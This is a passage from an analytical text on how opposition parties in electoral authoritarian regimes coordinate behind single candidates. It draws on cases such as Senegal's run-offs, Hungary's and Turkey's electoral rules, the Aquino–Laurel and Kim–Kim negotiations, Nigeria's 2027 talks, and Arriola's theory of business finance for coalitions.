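If all of their supporters had obeyed them, Wade would have had 47.7 percent and Diouf 48.4, and the minor candidates' voters would have decided the election. Instead, Diouf's total fell by about 3,000 votes, while Wade's rose by about 450,000, from 518,740 to 969,332. Vote totals cannot show who switched, but few of Kâ's supporters can have voted for Diouf unless Diouf lost a similar number of his own voters. Diop and colleagues report that the left wing of Kâ's party broke away immediately and campaigned against him as a traitor.

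Twelve years later, Wade was the president the opposition wanted to remove. He had said in 2007 that the constitution barred him from a third term, then changed his mind. In June 2011 he proposed letting a candidate win outright with 25 percent of the first-round vote. Kelly (2012) reports in *Senegal* that the bill failed after crowds protested outside the National Assembly, and that the protests grew into a movement of more than fifty parties and civic groups. The movement could not stop Wade from running, because judges he had appointed approved his candidacy.

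The opposition again entered the first round divided. DGE's *Résultats de l’élection présidentielle 2012* (2024), the election directorate's official record, reports 942,327 votes for Wade, or 34.81 percent. Under his failed bill, that would have been enough for another term. Instead he faced a runoff against Macky Sall, his former prime minister, whom every eliminated candidate endorsed. By the arithmetic above, Sall needed about 61 percent of their voters. He won 1,909,244 votes to Wade's 992,556. Wade had gained only about 50,000 votes between rounds, even though turnout had risen.

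The run-off also gave the losing parties bargaining power. Many had taken part in a national consultation that produced a charter of democratic reforms, including limits on presidential power. Sall had not taken part. Kelly notes that Sall publicly accepted the charter's conclusions only after the first round, when he needed allies, and that during the run-off campaign he still opposed abolishing the Senate, which the charter had criticized.

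In both elections, the first round decided who would lead the opposition, so the parties did not have to agree on a leader beforehand. Niasse and Ousmane Tanor Dieng, whose parties had belonged to the same coalition, could not agree on a single candidate for 2012, and voters put Sall ahead of them both. The parties still had to reach an agreement before the second round, less than a month later. It helped that they had already worked together to monitor the election in 2000 and to protest against Wade's bid for a third term in 2012.

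The opposition won Senegal's 2024 presidential election in the first round, so it did not need a deal between rounds. Ousmane Sonko, the most popular opposition leader, could not run because the Constitutional Council had excluded him over a defamation conviction. His party ran its secretary-general, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, instead. Faye was in jail too, but no court had convicted him, and the German broadcaster DW reported that he was released only days before the vote. He won 54.28 percent to 35.79 percent for Amadou Ba, a former prime minister. According to the American broadcaster VOA, Faye was the first opposition candidate since independence to win in the first round. He later made Sonko prime minister.

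More than a dozen other candidates shared only about 10 percent of the vote. Some politicians backed Faye before polling day, including Wade's old party, which endorsed him in the last days of the campaign after the Council had excluded its candidate too. But voters did most of the coordinating, having already settled on Sonko's side as the alternative to the government. Sonko's supporters stayed united after his exclusion because he and his party quickly named a single replacement. If several of his allies had competed to replace him, Faye might have needed a run-off, as Wade and Sall had.

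### Districts, lists and mixed systems

A parliament has many seats, so opposition parties can share them out more easily than a presidency. Where each district elects one member in a single round, every district works like a small version of the 38–33–29 example, and the opposition needs one agreement for each seat it might lose by splitting the vote. A party that stands down in one district can ask its partners to stand down in another.

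Division does little harm, however, if each party is strong in a different region. KANU won 100 of Kenya's 188 elected seats in 1992 with roughly a third of the vote. Brown found that in all but 40 seats the winner had more than half the vote, so the losing parties could not have won those seats by uniting unless they also won over new voters. Vote splitting clearly gave KANU the seat in only ten or so districts. KANU would have kept its majority without them, because Moi could appoint another 12 members.

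Unequal district sizes hurt the opposition more. Foeken and Dietz calculate that KANU's seats averaged about 33,000 registered voters, compared with 52,000 for the opposition's. Nairobi, which supported the opposition, had six times as many voters per seat as the North Eastern province. Foeken and Dietz conclude that the opposition parties would have won a combined majority if the districts had been more equal in size.

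Small districts can also discourage parties from joining a national coalition. Wahman points out that in Kenya, where one ethnic group's support could win a local seat, even a hopeless presidential campaign could help a leader remain his group's main representative.

Under proportional representation, parties can usually run separate lists and form a coalition after the vote. But a party wins no seats if it falls below the threshold, the minimum share of the vote needed to enter parliament. With a 10 percent threshold, three opposition parties with 8 percent each get nothing, and the seats their combined 24 percent would have won go to larger parties. In Turkey in 2002, parties that had received about 45 percent of the vote fell below the threshold, and the Justice and Development Party (AKP), then a newcomer, took almost two-thirds of the seats with 34 percent. Small parties therefore have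 to join a larger list or merge before the election, while a party comfortably above the threshold can wait.

Mixed systems, which elect some members from districts and others from lists, give parties conflicting incentives. To win the districts, they should agree on one candidate in each. But a local candidate also draws attention to the party's list, so a party that stands down in a district may lose list votes there. Gandhi cites research by Federico Ferrara and Erik Herron that found this effect discourages parties from cooperating before elections. A joint list would solve the problem, but the parties would then have to agree on the order of its names as well as on who runs in each district.

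### Rewriting the rules against coalitions

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz made it harder for opposition parties to cooperate under Hungary's mixed electoral system. Until 2010, the single-member districts had two rounds of voting, and parties could withdraw in favour of each other after seeing the first-round results. A law passed in 2011 abolished the second round, so opposition parties had to divide up the districts before the vote.

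Opposition parties could still keep separate national lists. To run one, a party needed candidates in at least 27 of the 106 districts, spread over nine counties and Budapest. Before the 2018 election, the Socialists and the Democratic Coalition agreed to divide the districts. The Socialists and their partner took 60, the Democratic Coalition took 46, and each side ran its own list.

In December 2020, parliament raised the requirement to 71 districts in 14 counties and Budapest. Two separate lists now need at least 142 candidates between them, so two parties must either run against each other in at least 36 districts or form a joint list. The government argued that the change would stop sham parties from running just to collect campaign subsidies, which had been a real problem. But it also forced parties with very different supporters to appear under one name, as six did in 2022.

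In Hungary, a party running alone needs 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament, while a joint list needs 10 percent if it has two parties and 15 percent if it has three or more. None of these rules hinders a single large party that can find candidates everywhere, so they did not protect Fidesz against Tisza in 2026.

Turkey's government first made alliances easier and then reduced their value. In 2018 the AKP's nationalist ally, the MHP, risked missing the 10 percent threshold. A new law let parties form official alliances, and every party in an alliance passed the threshold if their combined vote did. Each province's seats also went first to alliances, based on their combined votes, and then to the parties within them. Opposition parties used the law too.

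In 2022 Turkey's government lowered the threshold to 7 percent but stopped combining the partners' votes when distributing seats. Turkey divides each party's vote by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the highest results. In a province with five seats, the ruling party might win 46 percent of the vote, opposition party X 40 and its ally Y 14. Under the 2018 rules, X and Y counted as one bloc with 54 percent and would have won three seats, two for X and one for Y. Under the 2022 rules, the same votes give the opposition only two seats. The fifth seat goes to the ruling party, because a third of its vote (15.3) is more than Y's 14.

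X and Y can recover the seat if Y's candidates run on X's list, as candidates from several small opposition parties did in 2023. But Y has to give up its own name on the ballot and trust X to place its candidates high enough on the list. The change also hurt small parties allied with the government, so its effect depended on which side got more of its vote from small parties.

### Whether run-offs help or merely delay unity

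Run-offs seem likely to encourage division, because coming second is worth more when it leads to another round, and a candidate with no hope of winning can still trade an endorsement for a post. Gandhi found some evidence of this in presidential elections under dictatorship. Where the rules provided for a run-off, there were roughly 34 to 44 percent more opposition candidates, depending on the statistical model, though the lower estimate could easily be due to chance. But the leading opposition candidate's share of the vote was no smaller, which suggests that most of the additional candidates were minor.

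A greater danger is that the second round never takes place. *Runoff Comebacks in Comparative Perspective* (Passarelli and Bergman 2022) covers 423 presidential elections held under two-round rules in 73 countries between 1945 and 2020. The first round decided 57 percent of them, and 69 percent of those in Africa. The first-round runner-up won 53 of the 181 run-offs, or 29 percent.

The 29 percent figure comes from elections that Passarelli and Bergman describe as democratic, and the candidate who came from behind may have been the president's own, so the figure does not measure an opposition's chance of beating an authoritarian ruler. The number of contests decided in the first round is more relevant to parties that plan to unite between rounds. Senegal's opposition had no chance to do so in 2007, because Wade won 56 percent in the first round.

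Waiting until the run-off to unite makes most sense when reliable polls put the ruler well below half the vote and opposition supporters dislike the ruler more than they dislike each other. Both conditions seem to have held in Senegal in 2000 and 2012. Separate campaigns are much riskier if the ruler is close to a majority. A joint candidate might win over the few undecided voters needed to force a second round, and parties campaigning separately may have too few observers to catch a small fraud.

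The interval between rounds also gives the ruler time to respond. Diouf used it to win back Kâ, with little effect. In Zimbabwe in 2008, Morgan Tsvangirai led Robert Mugabe 48 percent to 43 percent in the first round, but withdrew before the second because of violent attacks on his supporters. If another opposition party had joined him earlier and brought even 3 percent of the vote, he could have won without a run-off.

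## How rival parties agree on one candidate

When an opposition cannot count on a run-off, some of its leaders have to give up their presidential bids before the vote. They usually get a promise of office in return, such as a ministry or the vice-presidency. The promise is worth something only if the coalition wins and the new president keeps it.

### What the junior partner weighs

Suppose a smaller party has to choose between joining a coalition and running alone. It joins if

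c × k × B > a × W + s

Here c is the coalition's chance of winning, k is the chance that the winner keeps the promise, and B is the value of the promised post. On the other side, a is the party's chance of winning alone, W is the value of the top office, and s is the value of keeping the party's own brand and seats.

Suppose, for illustration, that B = 40, a = 0.05, W = 100 and s = 8. Running alone is then worth 0.05 × 100 + 8 = 13. If the coalition has an even chance of winning (c = 0.5), joining is worth 20k, so the party joins only if k exceeds 0.65. If c = 0.3, joining is worth at most 12, so no degree of trust is enough to make the party join.

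A weaker ruler does not always make the deal easier, because the party's chance of winning alone rises too. If c rises to 0.8 and a to 0.2, running alone is worth 28 and k has to exceed 0.875. A party that puts its chance of winning alone at 32 percent or more will refuse the post, even if the coalition is certain to win and the party trusts its partner completely. A leader who mistakenly believes his chances are that high will also refuse.

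### Why the promise is hard to trust

A commitment problem arises when one party can't trust another to keep a promise once it holds power. Gandhi traces this problem to the powers of the presidency. Suppose party B stands aside for party A in return for a ministry. B would rather have a junior post than none, so the unequal split should not prevent a deal. But as president, A's leader could refuse to appoint B's leader, dissolve the legislature, or declare a state of emergency as a pretext for banning B. Legislative powers such as the veto are less of a threat because they would weaken B only gradually.

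Gandhi therefore expects coordination to fail most often when the ruler seems ready to leave and the winner would inherit strong powers over other politicians. Data on presidential elections under dictatorship gave this some support, but Gandhi had to use rough measures. She took a politician's departure from the ruling party to run against it as a sign that the ruler was ready to leave. She measured coordination by the leading challenger's vote share, which can also be large because that challenger is popular.

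One proposed solution is to agree to weaken the presidency after the election. Some scholars think such an understanding helped Kenya's opposition unite in 2002. Gandhi doubts that it could have reassured anyone, since a new president could break that promise too. Kibaki's partners later accused him of breaking their pact.

### When leaders think they need each other

*Opposing Power* (Ong 2022) argues that opposition leaders form coalitions only when they believe that the ruler is vulnerable and that they cannot win without one another. A single setback for the government rarely convinces all of them that the ruler is vulnerable, because official media hide the government's weakness and citizens hide their opinions. Several setbacks in quick succession, such as an economic crisis, mass protests and the defection of a minister, are harder to dismiss. To see that they need each other, leaders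 must know roughly how strong each party is and expect its supporters to vote for a partner's candidate.

Ong and Gandhi disagree about how a ruler's weakness affects cooperation between opposition parties. Ong thinks the prospect of victory pushes the parties together, whereas Gandhi thinks it can make them more afraid of each other. A weak ruler can have both effects at the same time.

Ong tests the theory on two pairs of countries. Opposition parties in both Malaysia and Singapore learned to divide up districts so that they did not run against each other. The Malaysian parties also campaigned jointly in 1990, 1999, 2013 and 2018, after splits in the ruling party, protests and economic trouble had made the government look beatable. The Singaporean parties never did, because the governing People's Action Party never looked close to losing. The other pair is the Philippines in 1986 and South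 Korea in 1987. Both governments were clearly in trouble, but only the Philippine opposition leaders concluded that they needed each other.

### The Philippines in 1986

By late 1985 the Philippine economy was in deep crisis, President Ferdinand Marcos was ill, and his American allies were losing patience with him. The opposition had two likely candidates. Corazon Aquino was the widow of opposition leader Benigno Aquino, whose 1983 assassination had set off mass protests. She was popular but had no party machine. Salvador Laurel led UNIDO, the best-organized opposition party, but many people distrusted him as a traditional politician.

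Attempts to agree on a selection procedure had already failed. In November 1984 a group that included Aquino asked eleven possible candidates to sign a declaration of unity. Laurel was one of two who refused, and he set up a rival committee. UNIDO nominated him in June 1985. When Marcos called a snap election that November, all nine signatories backed Aquino, and a petition urging her to run soon had a million signatures.

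Aquino offered Laurel the vice-presidency. Laurel also wanted to be prime minister, with a cabinet post of his choice, a quarter of the other cabinet jobs for his party, and a say in all appointments. He insisted that they both run under UNIDO's name. Aquino's advisers called this blackmail, and three days before nominations closed, Laurel announced that the talks had collapsed.

Cardinal Jaime Sin, the head of the Catholic Church in Manila, bluntly told Aquino that she had no organization and Laurel that he lacked her appeal. On 11 December both registered as presidential candidates, then withdrew and filed a joint ticket an hour before the midnight deadline. Aquino had agreed to run under UNIDO's name and promised a deal on appointments.

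The name mattered because the party that the election commission recognized as the "dominant opposition party" could post watchers at polling stations. Laurel also expected UNIDO to keep its standing for future elections even if Marcos won. Laurel became prime minister, as promised, after protesters and rebellious soldiers forced Marcos out in February 1986, but Aquino abolished the post a month later.

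### South Korea in 1987

South Korea's military government agreed to a direct presidential election in June 1987, after huge street protests. It also restored Kim Dae-jung's political rights, perhaps hoping he would run against Kim Young-sam. Both Kims said the opposition needed a single candidate, but neither could prove he was the stronger one. Their party was only months old, and the law banned the publication of polls on political preferences. The last direct presidential election had been in 1971. Kim Young-sam had led the first round of the opposition's ballot to choose its candidate for that election by 421 votes to 382, just short of a majority, but Kim Dae-jung had won the second by 458 to 410.

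Without polls, the two camps judged their support by the size of their rallies, and each drew more than a million people in Seoul. When the candidates campaigned in each other's home regions, hostile crowds threw stones and eggs, so neither could expect many votes there if the other withdrew. The Korean ballot also had no vice-president, so a Kim who withdrew would have disappeared from it, whereas Laurel's supporters could still vote for a ticket with his name on it.

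Kim Dae-jung offered to withdraw if he could appoint the organizers of 36 district branches that the party had yet to set up. Kim Young-sam refused. He also turned down a party ballot, a series of televised debates and joint rallies, and a newspaper chairman's suggestion that he choose first between the candidacy and the party leadership. Someone then proposed that one run in 1987 and the other five years later, but they could not agree on who would go first. Kim Young-sam accepted the offer about the branches only when Kim Dae-jung was already leaving to found a new party. Much of this account comes from Kim Dae-jung's autobiography, and he had reason to present himself as the more flexible one.

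Kim Dae-jung also thought that a divided field would help him. He expected Roh Tae-woo and Kim Young-sam, who came from the same region, to split its 7.5 million votes, and a minor conservative candidate to take other votes from Roh. He expected to sweep the 3.6 million votes of his own region and come first in the north, which had 11.6 million. Roh won, and Kim Dae-jung came third with 27 percent, behind Kim Young-sam with 28. Both Kims had rated their chances so highly that a lesser post was unlikely to satisfy either of them.

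Ong makes a good case that information about relative strength matters, but the Philippine ballot also had a second office for the leaders to share, and South Korea's did not. Both negotiations could easily have ended differently, since Aquino conceded only an hour before the deadline and Kim Young-sam conceded too late. Ong's theory is therefore more useful for identifying which negotiations will be difficult than for predicting which will fail.

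### Party members and ideology

Leaders also have to get their own parties to accept the agreement. In Egypt's 2005 parliamentary election, many local candidates of an opposition alliance stayed in the race after their national leaders told them to withdraw. Leaders can compensate such candidates or threaten to expel them, but both are hard for a poor party. A leader who cannot control local candidates also has less to offer a partner.

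Members are more likely to rebel when the allied parties are ideologically far apart. The parties can reduce this risk by leaving disputed subjects out of their joint programme. In 2005 an alliance in Yemen whose largest parties were Islamist and socialist published a reform platform that did not mention Islamic law.

Polarization between the government and its opponents can bring opposition parties together. Ong cites research by Selçuk and Hekimci on Turkey, where growing anger at repression pushed ideologically opposed parties to cooperate more closely. Cooperation therefore depends partly on whether the deepest hostility is between the opposition and the ruler or among the opposition parties themselves.

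### Ways of choosing the leader

Direct talks between the main rivals are quick and private, and they can settle the candidacy and the other posts together. They work best when everyone can see who is stronger. Otherwise both sides have reason to exaggerate their strength, and the leader more willing to let the talks fail can demand more. Laurel got UNIDO's name on the ticket partly because Aquino was more afraid of a split than he was.

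Polls can help rival parties choose a candidate if the parties agree beforehand on who will conduct them and what to ask. The most useful question is which candidate would do better in a two-way race against the ruler, since the favourite among opposition supporters may repel other voters. Polls often cannot show which of two close rivals is ahead. If two candidates have 30 and 28 percent in a sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error on that two-point gap is nearly five points. Respondents may also conceal their views where opposing the government is dangerous.

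A primary produces a public count, which the loser will find harder to dispute than a poll. Hungary's opposition held a primary in 2021 to choose its candidate for prime minister. But primaries are expensive, and the people who take part may be more partisan than the voters the coalition needs. A primary also shows the government whom to attack. María Corina Machado won the Venezuelan opposition's primary in 2023 with more than 90 percent of the vote, but the authorities kept her off the ballot.

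Past elections also show how much support each opposition leader has. This may be part of what African opposition leaders learn from repeated contests, as Ajwang and Lugano argue. By 2002, two elections had shown Kenya's opposition leaders that none of them could come close to a majority alone. Newcomers are harder to assess. Before Uganda's 2016 election, the veteran challenger Kizza Besigye and the former prime minister Amama Mbabazi each claimed to be the better candidate. Mbabazi had money and contacts inside the government but had never run for president. He won just over 1 percent of the vote, and Besigye won 36 percent. Uniting would not have changed the official result, because President Yoweri Museveni had 61 percent.

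Rivals who cannot accept each other as leader may agree on an outsider or a temporary leader. Much of Aquino's appeal came from not being a politician, but this also meant that she needed Laurel's organization. Malaysia's opposition chose the 92-year-old Mahathir Mohamad in 2018 on the understanding that he would later hand power to Anwar Ibrahim, but the partners disagreed about when he should do so.

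### Making promises harder to break

A written pact makes it easier to expose a partner who breaks it. In Tanzania in 2015, the parties in the Ukawa coalition signed a memorandum agreeing to field a single candidate for every office and to share power if they won. They lost, so the power-sharing agreement never took effect. Even a public pact offers limited protection, because no outside body can enforce it. Ong points out that a new president can blame delays on a lack of money or on officials left over from the old regime.

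Dividing the ministries before the election makes the promise to share power more specific and shows voters what the new government would look like. But a president who can appoint ministers can usually dismiss them too. A junior partner has better protection in a parliamentary system if the government needs its votes to survive. That partner may gain more from being allowed to contest winnable districts than from a promised ministry.

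A fixed term limits how long the other partners have to wait. It is more credible when the constitution sets it than when a candidate promises to leave. South Korea's new constitution allowed a president only one five-year term, so whichever Kim went first would have had to step down, although nothing would have obliged him to support the other. Both eventually won the presidency anyway, Kim Young-sam in 1992 and Kim Dae-jung in 1997.

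The safest benefits for a junior partner are those it receives before the vote. Laurel got his party's name on the ticket, Kim Dae-jung asked for control of local branches, and others have wanted money. In the earlier example with c = 0.3, suppose the party could join and still keep 6 of the 8 points that its brand and seats are worth. It would then join if 12k + 6 exceeded 13, which requires k to be above about 0.58. Because it risks less, the party could accept a deal that it would otherwise have refused however much it trusted its partner.

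### Nigeria's talks before the 2027 election

Nigeria's opposition parties were still negotiating in early December 2026, six weeks before the presidential election of 16 January 2027. Observers dispute whether the country is an electoral authoritarian regime or a flawed democracy. It satisfies the alternation rule because President Goodluck Jonathan lost in 2015 to the All Progressives Congress (APC), which was formed by a merger of opposition parties. But Oboh reported in *2027* (2026) that the APC's opponents now allege irregularities at the electoral commission and object to how the courts handle political disputes.

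The APC's Bola Tinubu won the presidency in 2023 with 36.6 percent of the vote. Atiku Abubakar got about 29 percent and Peter Obi about 25, close enough for each to claim that he should lead. Both have since changed parties and are running again, so the 2023 results may not reflect their present strength.

According to *Search for single candidate* (Salaudeen, 2026), the current talks began at a summit in August. The parties set up groups to draft five agreements, including one on a transition government limited to one four-year term and one on how to choose a joint candidate. At a second summit, on 30 November, they signed three documents on cooperation, democratic reform and electoral integrity, but did not settle the joint candidacy or how to share power. They promised joint rallies and asked a six-member committee to negotiate over the candidate.

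Oboh also described a framework prepared for the summit. It started with promises to keep talking and to stop attacking one another, with closer cooperation to be "earned through trust". Small promises can show which partners keep their word, but the parties had less than seven weeks left to test one another this way.

The candidates soon contradicted each other. Donald Duke, who is running for a smaller party, said all the candidates had signed a commitment to accept a collective choice. Two days later Atiku's spokesman said Atiku was already the coalition's candidate and would not step down, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Atiku had said the most popular candidate should run, but it was unclear how the parties would measure popularity. Shortly before the summit, another candidate, Governor Seyi Makinde of Oyo State, had also ruled out withdrawing.

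In *Nigeria*, Alike (2026) sees little sign that any of the main candidates will give way. Hakeem Baba-Ahmed, one of the party chairmen, says the coalition is keeping its choice secret to protect the candidate from government attacks. Pat Utomi, a member of the six-person committee, expects many of the candidates to step down but also argues, much as Kim Dae-jung did in 1987, that the opposition could win with several.

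Outside pressure has not settled the matter either. According to headlines published alongside THISDAY's *United on Stage, Divided on the Ballot* (2026), former president Olusegun Obasanjo endorsed Obi on 4 December and called on Atiku to step aside. Atiku's campaign told Obasanjo to stop "playing God". Cardinal Sin was a more useful mediator because both Aquino and Laurel were willing to listen to him.

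If nobody withdraws, the parties could still unite for a run-off, as some have considered doing. Nigeria has never held a presidential run-off, and would hold one only if no candidate won both the most votes and at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states.

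## Who pays for an opposition coalition

A party leader who doubts that a promised ministry will be delivered may still step aside in exchange for cash. *Financing Africa's democratic opposition* (Arriola, 2014) argues that African opposition coalitions depend on such payments, and therefore on whether business owners dare to fund a challenger.

In many African countries, politicians build a following within their own ethnic group by handing out money, goods and favours. A presidential candidate also needs votes from other groups, and the quickest way to get them is an endorsement from leaders who already have those votes. Those leaders have spent their own money on their supporters and are unlikely to endorse a candidate in return for only a promise. A sitting president can pay them from the treasury, but a challenger needs private money, which has to come from business because most voters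 are too poor to donate.

In the formula for the junior partner's choice, a payment P made before the vote adds to the value of joining:

P + c × k × B > a × W + s

In the earlier example with c = 0.3, the party refused to join without such a payment. If P is 5, the party joins as long as it thinks the winner has more than about a two-thirds chance of keeping the promise. If P is more than 13, it joins even if it thinks the promise is worthless.

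Paying in advance creates a new risk, because a leader who already has the money may not campaign very hard. The president can also make a counter-offer, and usually has more to spend. And if donors spread their money among several challengers, each can afford to run alone. *Opposition Bargaining across Ethnic Cleavages* (Arriola 2012) finds that donations help coalition talks most when they go to a few selected politicians.

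### How rulers kept business loyal

*Financial Institutions* (2018) describes how Africa's first presidents after independence built what Arriola calls financial reprisal regimes. Their governments owned banks, steered credit to favoured sectors and restricted access to foreign currency. An importer who paid for an opponent's rallies could lose both the loans and the foreign currency the business needed.

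These controls were generally looser where the founding president came from a community that grew coffee, tea or other export crops. Those presidents usually let commercial banks spread, because the people getting richer were their own supporters. Other founding presidents had reason to fear that wealthy farmers and traders from rival groups would finance an opposition.

State-directed lending performed poorly, partly because well-connected borrowers did not repay their loans. After the economic downturn of the late 1970s and early 1980s, governments needed outside money to keep this lending going. Once the Cold War ended, Western donors and international lenders increasingly demanded financial reform in return. *The Liberalization of Capital* (2012) explains why some governments complied more readily than others. Reform posed little political risk to rulers who had won business support with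 easy credit, but much more to those who had controlled business by withholding credit.

Arriola compares Kenya and Cameroon in detail, and Takai (2013), in a review of *Multiethnic Coalitions in Africa*, summarizes the sequence in each.

| | Kenya | Cameroon |
|---|---|---|
| Founding president's community | Export farmers | Not export farmers |
| Early controls on credit | Loose | Strict |
| What kept the state solvent | Loans and aid | Oil |
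| Response to demands for financial reform | Accepted | Refused |
| Business credit in the 1990s | Grew | Fell sharply |
| Coalition talks | Succeeded in 2002 | Failed in 2004 |

In Kenya, Mwai Kibaki's advisers raised money from business and used it to secure endorsements, first from prominent local figures and then from national politicians. In Cameroon, business owners still needed President Paul Biya's goodwill, and the opposition parties could not agree on a candidate despite long negotiations.

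### The evidence from African elections

Arriola, in *Multiethnic Coalitions in Africa*, counts 85 contested elections for president or prime minister between 1990 and 2005. In 32 of them, parties from more than one ethnic group or region backed a single candidate before the first round. These coalitions won in 15 of the 27 turnovers in Africa in the period. If all 27 took place in the 85 elections, coalitions won 47 percent of the time and other oppositions won 23 percent. The selection problem applies to this gap too.

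Arriola also estimates how often division hurt the opposition, using 74 African presidential elections that ruling parties won against opposition candidates between 1985 and 2005. In nine of them, the top three challengers together had more votes than the winner. In another 22, their combined vote was within ten percentage points of the winner's. He thinks a united campaign might also have changed the result in some of those 22, but it would have had to win new voters.

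No accurate records of business donations exist, so Arriola (2012) tested his theory indirectly in *Multiethnic Opposition Coalitions in African Elections*, using the number of commercial banks, the amount of credit going to the private sector, and how long the president of the chamber of commerce had held the post. A business owner with several banks to choose from is harder to punish. A chamber president who stays for decades suggests that business leaders have settled into an alliance with the government.

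Coalitions were more likely where there were more banks and more private credit, and less likely where chamber presidents stayed in office longer. These measures predicted coalitions more consistently than electoral rules or ethnic divisions did, but their effects were not necessarily large. In its summary, *Capital and Opposition in Africa* (2013), Arriola's article on the same elections, reports only that financial autonomy "significantly increases the likelihood" of a coalition, without giving the size of the effect.

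In Takai's table of the book's results, oil exports and high government spending went with fewer coalitions, and economic growth with more. The growth result is easier to explain with Arriola's theory, since businesses have more money to give in good years. It is harder to explain if parties unite mainly because a bad economy has made the ruler look beatable.

### Does the money come first?

Coalitions might cause freer finance rather than result from it. A government facing a united opposition may try to win business support by relaxing its controls, and Arriola himself finds that paying taxes and trading across borders became easier after coalitions formed, even when the coalitions lost. The best answer to this objection is to trace the banking system back to the crops that the founding president's community grew in the 1960s, which an opposition alliance in the 1990s could not have influenced.

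It does not rule out other links between the 1960s and the 1990s. Kenya's founding president, Jomo Kenyatta, was a Kikuyu, and so was Kibaki. Some of the money for Kibaki's campaign may have come from Kikuyu business owners who wanted a Kikuyu in office and would have given less to another challenger.

Donors may also back the likely winner. In 2002 President Moi could not run again and his party was splitting, so giving to the opposition was safer and more likely to be rewarded than before. Kenya's financial reforms had begun well before the 1997 election, when the opposition still ran divided. Gradual reform can explain how the opposition became able to afford a coalition, but Moi's departure explains the timing much better. Researchers could separate the two explanations if they knew whether the donations came before or after the opposition looked like winning. Arriola's account of Kibaki's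 fundraising relies on interviews from 2008, when Kibaki was president and people had reason to remember backing him early.

The Cameroonian half of the comparison has a similar weakness. Arriola writes that a united opposition would certainly have won any of the earlier elections in both countries. That is plausible for Cameroon in 1992, when Biya officially won with 40 percent against 36 for John Fru Ndi and 19 for Bello Bouba Maigari. But the main opposition parties boycotted the 1997 election, and in 2004 Biya officially won 71 percent, while his two leading challengers had about 22 percent between them. Opposition leaders who expected such a result had little reason to make sacrifices for a joint candidate, with or without money. A well-funded coalition might have done better, but probably not by enough to overturn the official margin.

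Arriola later helped develop a rival explanation, that opposition politicians stay divided because they hope for a post in the president's cabinet. *Democratic Subversion* (Arriola, DeVaro and Meng 2021) examines presidential elections in 35 African countries from 1990 to 2016. Before 62 percent of these elections, the president had appointed at least one opposition politician to the cabinet. Nearly two more candidates ran for president after such appointments, compared with an average of 8.6 candidates. The pattern held when the researchers left out candidates with less than 1 percent of the vote.

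The study's listed controls include oil income and national wealth but no measure of banking or credit, so it does not show whether government jobs or money matters more. The two may well work together, because a politician who cannot raise money from business needs a ministry more, and a president who controls credit can offer both jobs and money.

Some coalitions have formed with little money. In the Gambia in 2016, seven parties agreed on Adama Barrow, a little-known estate agent, and beat President Yahya Jammeh, who owned businesses across the economy. In the Philippines, Laurel settled for a promised office and his party's name on the ticket. In Malaysia, parties could trade districts. Arriola's theory is strongest where party leaders control blocs of votes, disagree little over policy and have nothing but money to offer each other.

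Free banking does not always protect donors either, because a government that has lost control of credit can still punish companies in other ways, as Ukraine's tax inspectors showed. Russia had more than a thousand banks in 2003, when police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, who had funded several opposition parties. The state then used tax claims to dismantle his oil company, Yukos. Khodorkovsky had other quarrels with President Vladimir Putin, but other wealthy Russians could still see a risk in funding the opposition.

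### Public money and small donations

Public funding can end parties' dependence on wealthy donors. In 1996, Mexico adopted a reform that the opposition had negotiated for, which gave parties large public budgets. The reform divided 30 percent of the money equally and 70 percent according to votes, and an independent electoral institute administered it. The ruling PRI lost its majority in the lower house the next year and the presidency in 2000.

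Public funding is easier to take away where the ruler controls the officials who administer it. In December 2017 Hungary's State Audit Office accused Jobbik, then the largest opposition party, of renting billboards owned by Lajos Simicska, a businessman who had fallen out with Orbán, at below the market price. Jobbik's fine and lost subsidy came to more than 660 million forints (about $2.5 million), four months before an election. In 2020 the government took half of every party's annual subsidy for its pandemic fund. This hurt Orbán's party, Fidesz, less because it could rely on state advertising to spread its message.

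Subsidies also usually depend on past results, so a new party gets little or nothing. Tisza had not run in Hungary's 2022 parliamentary election, so it did not qualify for the annual subsidy on that basis. Hungarian law also bars companies from donating to parties. Tisza therefore asked its supporters for small donations, which a government cannot stop by threatening a few rich people. But Tisza was already popular when it raised this money, and it ran alone, so it had no coalition partners to pay. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether small donations could hold several parties together.

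Small donors are hard to punish one by one, but their payments leave records. After a Russian court declared Alexei Navalny's organizations extremist in 2021, prosecutors brought cases against people who had kept sending them as little as a few hundred roubles. Hungary's government did not go that far, but in 2025 someone leaked the personal data of about 200,000 users of Tisza's app, showing people who preferred to support the party discreetly that they could be exposed.

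A court can also freeze the money after a party has collected it. Tanzania's main opposition party, Chadema, started a campaign for small donations in early 2025. That June the High Court suspended the party's political activities and barred it from using its assets. Party members had sued, complaining that the leadership shared money unfairly between the mainland and Zanzibar. Coalitions are especially open to such lawsuits because they must divide money among partners who may already distrust each other.

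### Money from abroad

Citizens living abroad are often richer than those at home, and their employers and banks are beyond the ruler's reach. Gambian emigrants raised money online for Barrow's campaign. But emigrants may have relatives at home whom the government can threaten, and they do not have to live with the consequences of the strategy they fund. Ethiopia's main opposition coalition depended heavily on emigrants in 2005, and many of them urged it to boycott parliament after a disputed election. The coalition split over whether to take its seats.

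Foreign governments seldom pay for the endorsements in Arriola's theory. They more often fund training, opinion polls, independent media and election monitoring, as they did in Serbia in 2000. Such funding can still help a coalition choose its candidate and monitor the vote count.

Much of this support disappeared in 2025. The United States had been setting aside nearly $3 billion a year for democracy, rights and governance programmes. In January President Trump froze most foreign aid, and in March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83 percent of the programmes run by USAID, its main aid agency. USAID stopped running aid programmes in July. The National Democratic Institute and the International Republican Institute, which had trained parties and observers in many electoral authoritarian regimes, laid off or furloughed much of their staff. Britain,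 Germany and France were also cutting their aid budgets, so European donors were poorly placed to fill the gap.

Foreign-agent laws restrict the money that remains. Georgia passed a law in 2024 requiring organizations that received more than a fifth of their income from abroad to register as serving a foreign power's interests. In April 2025 it also required government approval for most foreign grants. That August a court froze the accounts of seven organizations, including the International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy, the country's best-known domestic election monitor. A Georgian coalition that wants to check the official count now has to find more of the money at home, from donors the government can punish.

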